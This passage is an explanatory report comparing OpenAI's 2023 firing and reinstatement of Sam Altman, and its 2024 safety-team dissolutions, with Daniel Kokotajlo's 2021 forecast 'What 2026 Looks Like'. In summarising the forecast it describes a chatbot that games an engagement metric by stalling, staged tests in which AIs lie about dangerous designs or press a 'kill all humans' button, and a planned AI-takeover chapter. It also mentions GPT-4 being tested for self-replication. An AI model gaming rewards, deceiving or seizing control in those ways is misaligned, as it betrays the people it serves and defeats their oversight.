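# OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and 2024 safety departures compared with the 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like"

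## What are the forecast, the company and the events being compared?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within five days. In 2024 the company dissolved two teams that worked on the long-term dangers of AI, and journalists revealed that it had pressured departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. That June, current and former staff of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the Right to Warn letter, asking for protection for employees who speak publicly about the risks of AI.

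Two years before the firing, a researcher named Daniel Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year forecast of AI development up to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and helped lead the protest against the company, so he took part in some of the events that readers now compare with his forecast.

### The 2021 forecast

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021. He wrote it for a workshop on vignettes (short, concrete stories about the future) while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced technology might bring. He began with a history of 2022, then assumed it was true and asked what would most plausibly happen in 2023, and so on to 2026. He argued that most stories about the future start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is not how real events unfold. He stopped at 2026 to collect comments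 before writing about later years.

Each year in the forecast builds on the one before, so an early mistake can affect every later entry. If each of the five yearly entries had an even chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were right would be 1 in 32. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story. He claimed only that he knew of no other story that was as detailed and clearly more plausible, and he invited critics to produce one of their own from 2021.

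Most of the forecast concerns products and their effects on society: larger models, popular chatbots, chip shortages, AI-written propaganda and an internet split into rival territories. OpenAI appears in the entry for 2022, in a list of companies with very large models. Little of the forecast concerns conflict inside such companies.

The forecast and the arguments about OpenAI both use the term "alignment", which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Kokotajlo's entry for 2024, alignment fails in a small way. Developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, measured by average conversation length, and the chatbot learns to stall. The developers notice, change the measure and carry on.

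A warning shot is an incident in which an AI misbehaves visibly enough to alert people to a larger danger. Kokotajlo's forecast has no obvious warning shots in 2024, because the AIs do not yet deceive anyone cleverly. In the forecast for 2025, researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in a staged test. Hardly anyone is shocked, because other staged tests produce the opposite behaviour.

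### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began as a charity in December 2015. Its stated mission was and still is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, defines AGI more commercially as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

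The charity's directors concluded that donations would never pay for the computers and staff this required, so in March 2019 they set up a profit-seeking company under the charity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity.

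The charity's directors (the "nonprofit board" from here on) controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interest of someone or something else. In an ordinary company, they owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if the board harms them. A charity's directors must instead serve its charitable purpose, and may not take a share of the earnings for themselves. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* draws this contrast in discussing OpenAI.

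Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

By 2023 OpenAI's structure had more layers, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes. The charity wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, through which it controlled the business. A holding company pooled the interests of the charity, employees and investors, and was the majority owner of the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

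Financial stakes in OpenAI were divided very differently from control of it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, cites 2023 reporting that the charity's equity was about 2%. The charity also had the right to all profits above the caps, which would be worth a great deal if OpenAI succeeded on the scale it hoped for and otherwise nothing.

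Six people sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (an entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a policy researcher). Three other directors had left earlier in the year. The bylaws let a majority, then four directors, remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

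How well this protected the mission was always uncertain. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, points out that the protection depended on how the directors used their powers. It also depended on people the directors could not command. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make some 770 employees stay, and OpenAI built its models on Microsoft's computers.

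OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees earned these units over time, as is usual in technology companies. The part an employee has already earned is called vested equity, and people ordinarily expect to keep it when they leave. The 2024 scandal arose because departing employees could lose their vested equity under OpenAI's exit papers if they refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticising the company.

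The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, reviewed powerful models before release and was separate from the nonprofit board. OpenAI (2023) described its task as approving decisions by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021, before any law required such a review. The board examined documents in which staff of the two companies described how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks. These included the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to qualify for review. The board's remit covered deployment but not whether to train a larger model.

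On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure with a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission as well as its business. The change removed the caps on profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints all the company's directors, and when the restructuring closed it held 26% of the shares, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for investors and current and former staff. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control. Not For Private Gain (2026) judged the change a major loss for the public but welcomed one concession obtained by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

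### Three meanings of a dispute over safety

People often describe the events of 2023 and 2024 as a fight over AI safety. The phrase can refer to three kinds of disagreement, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

A dispute about danger is a disagreement over whether a particular model could do serious harm. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI reported that early versions were ineffective at this. If someone at the company had thought the test too weak and wanted to hold the model back while colleagues wanted to release it, that would have been a dispute about danger.

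A dispute about resources and procedures concerns how much computing power, staff and time safety work receives, and who must approve a release. People can have this dispute even if they agree that every existing model is harmless. In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, which did not exist. It pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June of that year. A dispute over whether the team received its share is about preparing for a future danger. A dispute over whether a new version of a model must go before the Deployment Safety Board is about procedures, whatever the model can do.

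The remaining possibility is a dispute about whether leaders can be trusted to report truthfully on the models or the safeguards. The nonprofit board was vulnerable to misreporting because half its members did not work at OpenAI and relied on managers for much of what they knew. When the board fired Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no example. Toner gave examples in May 2024, saying that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. The complaint about safety processes is a safety dispute in the sense meant here. The complaint about the fund also concerns trust, but it has no direct bearing on whether OpenAI's models were safe.

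Each kind of dispute requires different evidence. Test results and internal warnings about a model would show a dispute about danger, while budgets and release approvals would show one about resources and procedures. Establishing a dispute about trust requires comparing what leaders told the board with what they knew at the time. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the exact causes of the firing were still contested three years later, although an independent review had found a breakdown in trust.

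It also affects how much credit a forecaster can claim. Suppose someone predicts that an AI's frightening behaviour will turn a company's researchers against its managers. That prediction does not come true if a board dismisses the chief executive for misleading it about paperwork, even if the press would call both events "safety" stories.

### Chronology

Much of the evidence about the firing became public only in 2026, through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, put $38 million into it in its first years, and left its board in February 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning the charity into a moneymaking business. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*.

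After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The testimony and documents are therefore more useful here than the verdict, which does not settle whether the board had good reason to fire Altman.

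| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2021 | Kokotajlo posts the forecast, covering 2022 to 2026. |
| July 2023 | OpenAI forms the Superalignment team. |
| 17 November 2023 | The nonprofit board fires Altman. |
| 21–22 November 2023 | Altman returns as chief executive, with a new initial board of three. |
| March 2024 | An outside law firm concludes that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoins the board. |
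| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team, and its exit agreements become public. |
| June 2024 | Current and former staff of AI companies publish the Right to Warn letter. |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring as a public benefit corporation. |
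| 27 April 2026 | The trial of *Musk v. Altman* begins. |
| 18 May 2026 | The jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge dismisses his claims. |

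## What did the 2021 forecast say about conflict inside AI companies?

*What 2026 Looks Like* describes open conflict between staff and management only once, in the entry for 2026, and that conflict is over what chatbots may say about taxes and regulation. Kokotajlo did not predict a safety revolt, boardroom crisis or exodus of safety staff at any AI company, and the forecast does not mention boards of directors, resignations or company safety teams.

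In "What 2026 Looks Like," AI companies mostly act as single units. In 2024, for instance, they spend their money on refining existing models instead of training bigger ones, and Kokotajlo mentioned nobody inside them who disagreed. The story has plenty of conflict elsewhere. The United States and China fight over chips with tariffs and export controls, and Russia sets Americans who fear censorship against Americans who fear foreign interference. By 2026, the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin each rule a separate part of the internet.

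Kokotajlo's forecast often mentions "bureaucracies", which readers could mistake for a reference to office politics. He meant programs that combine many uses of an AI model, each handling part of a task. A small bureaucracy might search the web for a USB stick, compare prices and buy one. In an interview with Collier (2026) about the forecast, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo likened these bureaucracies to what developers now call agent frameworks.

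### Worried researchers, 2023 to 2025

In the entry for 2023, what Kokotajlo called the "AI risk community" comes to expect advanced AI sooner than before, and almost half its members think a point of no return will probably arrive by 2030. He had explained this idea in his 2020 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, *Persuasion Tools*. He counted an AI takeover as happening once it was too late to reduce the risk, which could be well before any AI held power.

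New arguments and the uncanny experience of talking to the latest chatbots change these people's minds. They respond by starting to build an AI system to automate interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because examining neurons by hand is slow and dull. They do not resign, campaign against a company or ask anyone to delay a model. Kokotajlo did not specify where they work. Some would presumably have jobs at AI companies, as some did in 2021, but in the story they act as a community with its own research plans and never confront an employer.

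In the forecast's entry for 2024, mistakes are corrected quickly and there are no obvious warning shots. That removes the most likely cause of a confrontation, because an employee who wanted to stop a release would have little evidence to show a manager.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements with a long-standing interest in AI risk, grow more worried about propaganda. Companies have started training chatbots and news feeds to "nudge" users towards some opinions and away from others. A bipartisan movement forms against these trends. Kokotajlo describes it as part of American politics at large and doesn't mention company staff.

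"What 2026 Looks Like" comes closest to describing grounds for a safety dispute in its account of research in 2025. Members of the alignment community ask AIs about their intentions, such as whether bigger versions of them would kill people. They also stage situations to see whether an AI will act treacherously when it could gain by it. In some tests, AIs press a "kill all humans" button or lie to people about how dangerous a proposed AI design is. In others, they say they are not aligned and explain how unaligned AI will soon kill everyone.

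In the forecast, this evidence persuades nobody, because researchers can contrive a test to support almost any conclusion, and can even get AIs to explain that Islam is true. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had included the religious claim as a control. If an AI can be coaxed into saying that, its willingness to press a button may not mean much. He later tried the experiment on ChatGPT and, after a lot of coaxing, mostly succeeded.

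In the forecast, the findings attract sensational press coverage, but no manager suppresses them, no researcher leaks them, and no company changes its plans. A dispute about danger requires at least one side to find the evidence convincing, but Kokotajlo described evidence too erratic to convince anyone who was not already worried.

### The clash over chatbots' political speech

In the forecast, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and many ask about the chatbots' feelings and politics. Training rewards answers that users find interesting, so chatbots in the Western left's part of the internet describe their pleasures and pains, call the status quo unjust and say they wish for world peace.

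In the forecast, most of the pressure on companies to change their chatbots' answers comes from outside. A chatbot offends some group of people, they spread screenshots, and the company alters the training until the chatbot answers differently. Some companies also try to stop their chatbots from claiming to have feelings. Users find this boring and get around it, for example by asking what feelings the chatbot would have if it had any. The companies settle for making the chatbots give a disclaimer first.

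Kokotajlo then described, in a parenthesis, the forecast's only open clash between staff and management. Some chief executives try to stop their chatbots from making statements that might soon build support for higher taxes or heavier regulation of business, and many of their employees oppose them. The executives win some of these battles, lose others and choose not to fight many of them.

Kokotajlo expected employees of AI companies to defy their chief executives and sometimes win. He did not name a company or say whether employees would use petitions, leaks or threats to leave. The dispute he described is about a company's financial interest in what its product tells the public. No one in that dispute believes that a model is dangerous, wants more resources for safety work or accuses an executive of misleading the board.

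Kokotajlo paired "regulation" with taxes, which suggests he meant ordinary business costs, and the AI regulations he described in the same entry are patchy, poorly enforced laws against AI propaganda. The word could still in principle include rules on AI safety, which would bring the passage closer to the later events at OpenAI.

The politics of 2021 probably explain why Kokotajlo imagined employees defending a chatbot's support for higher taxes against a cost-conscious chief executive. He told Collier that many technology companies then seemed to be openly on the left and to influence public debate by deciding what users could post. He expected them to keep influencing it with AI.

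### The unfinished chapter on 2027

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story past 2026. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he added a note to the forecast saying that his unfinished draft for 2027 included AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future at people's expense. When he wrote the story, he thought advanced AI was as likely to arrive before about 2029 as after. The trends behind the story led to takeover in 2027 and to a "singularity", a period of runaway technological change, between 2027 and 2029.

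He published the note because he suspected that many readers had misunderstood the story. People who expected advanced AI to take 20 years or more had thought the story seemed about right, without noticing how close its last year was to an AI takeover. He challenged them to name an ability AI would need to take over or to speed up AI research that the AIs in his version of 2026 lacked even in a weak form.

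In light of the note, the calm in the published entries for 2024 and 2025 comes shortly before a catastrophe. The people who dismiss the staged tests are therefore wrong to feel safe, even if the tests prove little. The researchers who feared in 2023 that a point of no return would come by 2030 turn out to be right.

"What 2026 Looks Like" does not describe what anyone at an AI company does in 2027. An AI takeover could follow a failed staff revolt, or happen without anyone at the company seeing the danger, but Kokotajlo mentioned neither possibility. He had written little even about how AI progress would speed up that year. A takeover also does not imply that a board would dismiss a chief executive, since a timely dismissal might have prevented the takeover.

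The note is also Kokotajlo's own description, more than a year later, of a draft he never published. But he wrote it most of a year before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so he cannot have shaped it to fit the crisis. He was already working at OpenAI by then, and he expected advanced AI somewhat sooner than he had in 2021. He attributed most of that change to public information rather than to what he had seen inside the company.

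Kokotajlo never published the chapter. In the note, he wrote that he had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and had wanted to put the earlier years online first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that OpenAI hired him a year after the forecast and that he was less free to speculate in public while he worked there. The difficulty of the writing explains why he stopped in August 2021, and the job explains why he did not resume.

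In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and other co-authors published *AI 2027*, a new scenario that runs through 2027. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write it, presents it as the promised sequel. *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025, with the world as it then was, so it cannot show what the lost draft contained. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI by then, and the project's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists experience at OpenAI among the things that informed the scenario. Any conflict inside a company in *AI 2027* could therefore come from what he had seen since 2021.

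### Kokotajlo's other writing of the period

Kokotajlo knew before he wrote the forecast that researchers could leave an AI company as a group. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, one of its vice presidents, was leaving (OpenAI 2020). Kokotajlo shared the announcement under the title *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* on LessWrong, the forum where he later published the forecast. According to the announcement, Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

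Readers of the post soon listed about ten other people who had left or were leaving OpenAI. One wrote that the departures made the company look more harmful with respect to AI risk, and another wondered what alignment research would remain there. Someone replied that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead the alignment team. Most of the people named in the discussion later worked at Anthropic, the rival AI company that Amodei co-founded.

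The parting was friendly in public, with Altman thanking Amodei and saying he looked forward to working with the new project. Still, it gave Kokotajlo a recent example of researchers leaving OpenAI together, and some of his readers had interpreted it as bad news for safety. Seven months later, he included nothing like it in any of the story's five years. He gave no reason, but he may have thought it was unlikely to happen again or would not much affect the course of AI.

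His essay *Persuasion Tools* is the background to the forecast's propaganda theme. He argued there that AI would make it easier to change people's minds, and that the resulting damage to collective reasoning would make it harder for society to notice and solve AI safety problems. He added that the damage could happen locally, in his own community or in the communities it was trying to influence. Those could include AI companies. But damaged reasoning would lead a company to overlook a danger, and a safety revolt requires staff who have noticed one. He also expected persuasion tools to leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies, which might have fewer schisms.

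*Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is the June invitation to the event for which Kokotajlo wrote the forecast. It includes two sample questions to show how participants might criticise each other's stories. They are whether the US government would step in at some point, and why twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Two examples in an invitation are weak evidence of what he thought important, but both concern governments, which matches the forecast, where most of the conflict involves states and political movements.

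Neither these pieces nor the late 2022 note contains an explicit prediction of a safety dispute inside an AI company. No such prediction by Kokotajlo from 2021 or 2022 has come to light, but his many short forum comments from those years could include one in passing.

### Can a reader infer safety disputes from the story?

A reader can infer a safety dispute from conditions that Kokotajlo did describe. In his 2023, companies earn back the cost of training a model within about a year and investors put a lot of money into start-ups, so managers have strong reasons to keep releasing products. Many people who study AI risk think that time is short. By 2025, some AIs lie about the danger of new designs, and the test results support opposite conclusions. By 2026, employees are fighting their chief executives over what a chatbot may say about tax. They would surely also fight over a system that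 some of their colleagues think could kill everyone. Ambiguous evidence could prolong that fight, because neither side could prove its case.

"What 2026 Looks Like" did not predict conflict inside AI companies, though Kokotajlo could sensibly have extrapolated it in 2021 from elements already in his forecast. The forecast includes frightening test results but predicts that they will not shock people. Ambiguity, which might have prolonged a dispute, prevents one from starting. Commercial pressure leads to chatbots that stall for time and to feeds that steer opinion, and political movements and online communities worry about this.

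Another weakness of the inference is that the same passages fit both a revolt and its absence, so they predict neither. If nobody at an AI company had quarrelled over safety between 2022 and 2026, admirers of the forecast could have pointed to the absence of warning shots, the quick fixes and the unpersuasive tests it describes, and credited Kokotajlo with foreseeing the calm.

"What 2026 Looks Like" does not mention resignations at AI companies, but Kokotajlo did not predict harmony or say that nobody would resign. His story covers the whole world in a few thousand words, so it leaves most things out. A reader in 2021 could have tested its sentence about taxes and regulation by checking whether chief executives restricted what their AIs said on those subjects and whether employees resisted. Kokotajlo published nothing that would have let a reader write a similar test for a boardroom crisis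 or the loss of a safety team.

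## How was Sam Altman fired and reinstated?

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not keep him out because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had promised them jobs.

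### How the board got its majority

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both technology investors, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left during the year. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 for *Musk v. Altman*. He said he had not been planning it, because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures produced one. They reduced the board from nine members to six, so a dismissal needed four votes instead of five, and there were exactly four directors besides Altman and Brockman.

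The four prepared in secret. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct at the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email. He feared a leak, and he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

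By acting in secret, the directors prevented Altman from organising a defence, but they also did not test their case on anyone whose support they would need. Sutskever suggested in his memo that the board talk to several named employees. He testified that he had not spoken to most of those involved and recalled no discussion with the other directors about speaking to them. In hindsight, he thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

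### The five days

The directors voted four to none to fire Altman, according to the account of the trial in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). They told him over a video call around noon California time, while he was watching the Las Vegas Grand Prix. Microsoft's executives found out about a minute before the public did.

OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, which had hindered its work. The board appointed Murati interim chief executive and said it expected "a seamless transition". It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company and report to Murati.

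Brockman quit that evening. Three senior researchers resigned in support of Altman: Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry. Gulf News described Madry as OpenAI's head of AI risk evaluation.

By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. Altman worked from his house in San Francisco with advisers including Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". The directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman come back, but had not done so when a deadline passed.

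That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. He remembered a call in which they were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He also said that he opposed the merger and that the other directors, especially Toner, were more supportive. Toner denied this. The Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she did not arrange the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support.

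On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was trying to bring them back. The directors refused and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. In a memo to staff that night, they stood by the dismissal and cited Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency". Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

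Nadella responded within hours by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. The company also committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

On Monday, employees sent the board an open letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and the board reinstated him and Brockman. More than 500 people had signed when reporters first obtained the letter. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Another count put the number of signatures at 745.

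Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the firing, was one of the signatories. His change of side was not enough to reverse the decision, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him on the four-person board that remained after Altman and Brockman left. The Irish Times reported that on Monday the three were prepared to find out whether the employees would really quit.

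They settled the next day. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

McCauley told the court that she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", and in that respect the structure worked. Investors lead the boards of most start-ups, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted during the crisis, but OpenAI's investors had no board votes and no advance notice of Altman's firing. Some explored legal action, but their prospects were probably poor because they had all signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their returns. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, could do little more than publicly call for Shear to quit.

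The structure gave the directors no comparable protection against the employees, and they first had to persuade them that the dismissal was justified. Employees learned from an internal memo that the cause was not malfeasance, but most had no other explanation beyond the phrase about candour. Murati testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She already knew much of the case against Altman because she had provided most of the screenshots.

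The directors also misjudged how much employees would care. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The board therefore had little reason to prepare evidence it could publish, and by the time the directors saw the reaction, Altman and Brockman were giving employees their own account.

The staff also had a financial reason to want the firing undone. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' stakes that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could turn their profit participation units into cash only through arranged sales like this one. The firing put the sale in doubt, and several investors considered writing down their stakes to nothing. Thrive was also leading the investors' effort to bring Altman back. Even an employee with no opinion of Altman could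 expect to be much richer if he returned. The sale went ahead after he was reinstated.

The share sale explains why employees wanted Altman reinstated better than it explains why they would be willing to leave. If they had all moved to Microsoft, their OpenAI units would have lost most of their value. They gained most if the threat to leave succeeded, which required the directors to believe it.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. It let employees keep the same colleagues and managers, whereas 700 people looking for work separately might each have hesitated for fear that the others would stay. The signatories told the board that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to use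 its technology, so the group could probably have resumed much of its work there. Other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, who ran the software company Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries.

Nadella testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. During the crisis he said publicly that he would back Altman at either company, and that Microsoft would benefit either way. Musk's lawyers alleged that Microsoft helped to engineer the overthrow of the board. Nadella disputed this, and the verdict did not settle the matter.

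Once the letter had 747 signatures, the directors could keep Altman out only by risking the loss of almost the whole staff. The charity would still have owned OpenAI's name and models, but the people able to build the next ones would have worked for Microsoft, which answered to its shareholders rather than to a charity. Because the directors' legal duty was to the mission, this would have been a poor result even if they were right about Altman.

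At a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. A charity with OpenAI's mission could in principle serve it by closing a company that had become harmful, but this argument is much weaker if the work would have continued at Microsoft with the same staff and technology. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

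### Why people signed the letter

The employees' stated complaints were mostly about the directors' behavior. They wrote that the board had not provided enough evidence for its claims about Altman and had been "negotiating in bad faith" with the company's executives, Fung reported for CNN. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their objection that the directors had replaced Murati within two days "against the best interests of the company". The signatories also cited the remark about destroying the company as a reason to think the directors unfit, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

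Testimony at the 2026 trial revealed motives that were not in the letter. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who was later on the AGI Readiness team, thought OpenAI was turning away from long-term safety work and towards products, but she backed Altman's return because she feared the company would otherwise collapse into Microsoft. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which reproduces a Business Insider report, quotes her as saying that his return seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

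Campbell was choosing between Altman at OpenAI and Altman at Microsoft. She no longer saw a way for OpenAI to continue under someone else, which was what the directors wanted. Someone who worried about safety and distrusted Altman could reasonably prefer that he answer to a charity's board, even a weakened one.

Murati's reasoning was similar. She testified that Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her, but she wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly, according to the Chinese news site iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

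Of the signatures on the letter, Sutskever's is the weakest evidence of confidence in Altman. A few weeks earlier, he had written that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and he had thought dismissal was the appropriate response. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary". When asked, he said he had not worried at the time about losing his stake in OpenAI.

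Some employees may have signed out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many had been afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. The pressure would have grown as more people signed, because by Monday evening only about two dozen had not. Others no doubt admired Altman and thought the directors had treated him unjustly.

These few witnesses described their motives more than two years later, in a trial where Altman's honesty was a central issue. Their accounts cannot show how many of the 747 signatories thought as they did, but they do show that the letter does not measure opinion on safety at OpenAI. Campbell and Sutskever wanted the same result as colleagues who thought Altman's approach to safety was fine and colleagues who had never considered the subject. Most signatories also could not have been rejecting the board's reasons, because the board had not told them what those were.

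The letter also differs from the one clash between staff and management in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, in which employees resist their chief executives. Almost all of OpenAI's staff defied the directors of a charity by threatening to resign unless their chief executive returned.

### The settlement and the new board

Neither side got everything it had asked for. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat. Altman also accepted an internal investigation into his conduct, which the new directors assigned to an outside law firm. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

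The initial board had three members. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. The employees' letter had suggested Taylor and Hurd, but Hurd did not return. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, although the employees had demanded that every director resign. Microsoft had tried to obtain a seat during the negotiations but received a non-voting observer.

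Campbell testified that the change of directors concerned her because the new ones did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She had supported Altman's return to keep OpenAI out of Microsoft's control, but his return involved replacing directors whose background she valued.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm finished its review. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven members, and D'Angelo was the only one who had voted to dismiss Altman.

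In 2024, a podcast host asked Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from developing AGI first. Altman answered that no one person should have total control over AGI and that a company needs robust governance. He conceded that although OpenAI's board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the clip to the jury in May 2026 as evidence that the charity did not really control the business. He also pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which according to Luciano-Adams included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Altman pointed out that the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. Legally, then, the board made all three decisions itself,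 though it made the last two under the threat of losing nearly all of OpenAI's employees.

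## Was the firing a dispute about safety?

The directors fired Altman mainly because they had stopped believing what he told them. They thought he had misreported facts about OpenAI's safety procedures, among other things, so safety was part of the dispute. There is very little evidence that any director considered a particular model dangerous or wanted the company to slow down.

### Explanations from November 2023

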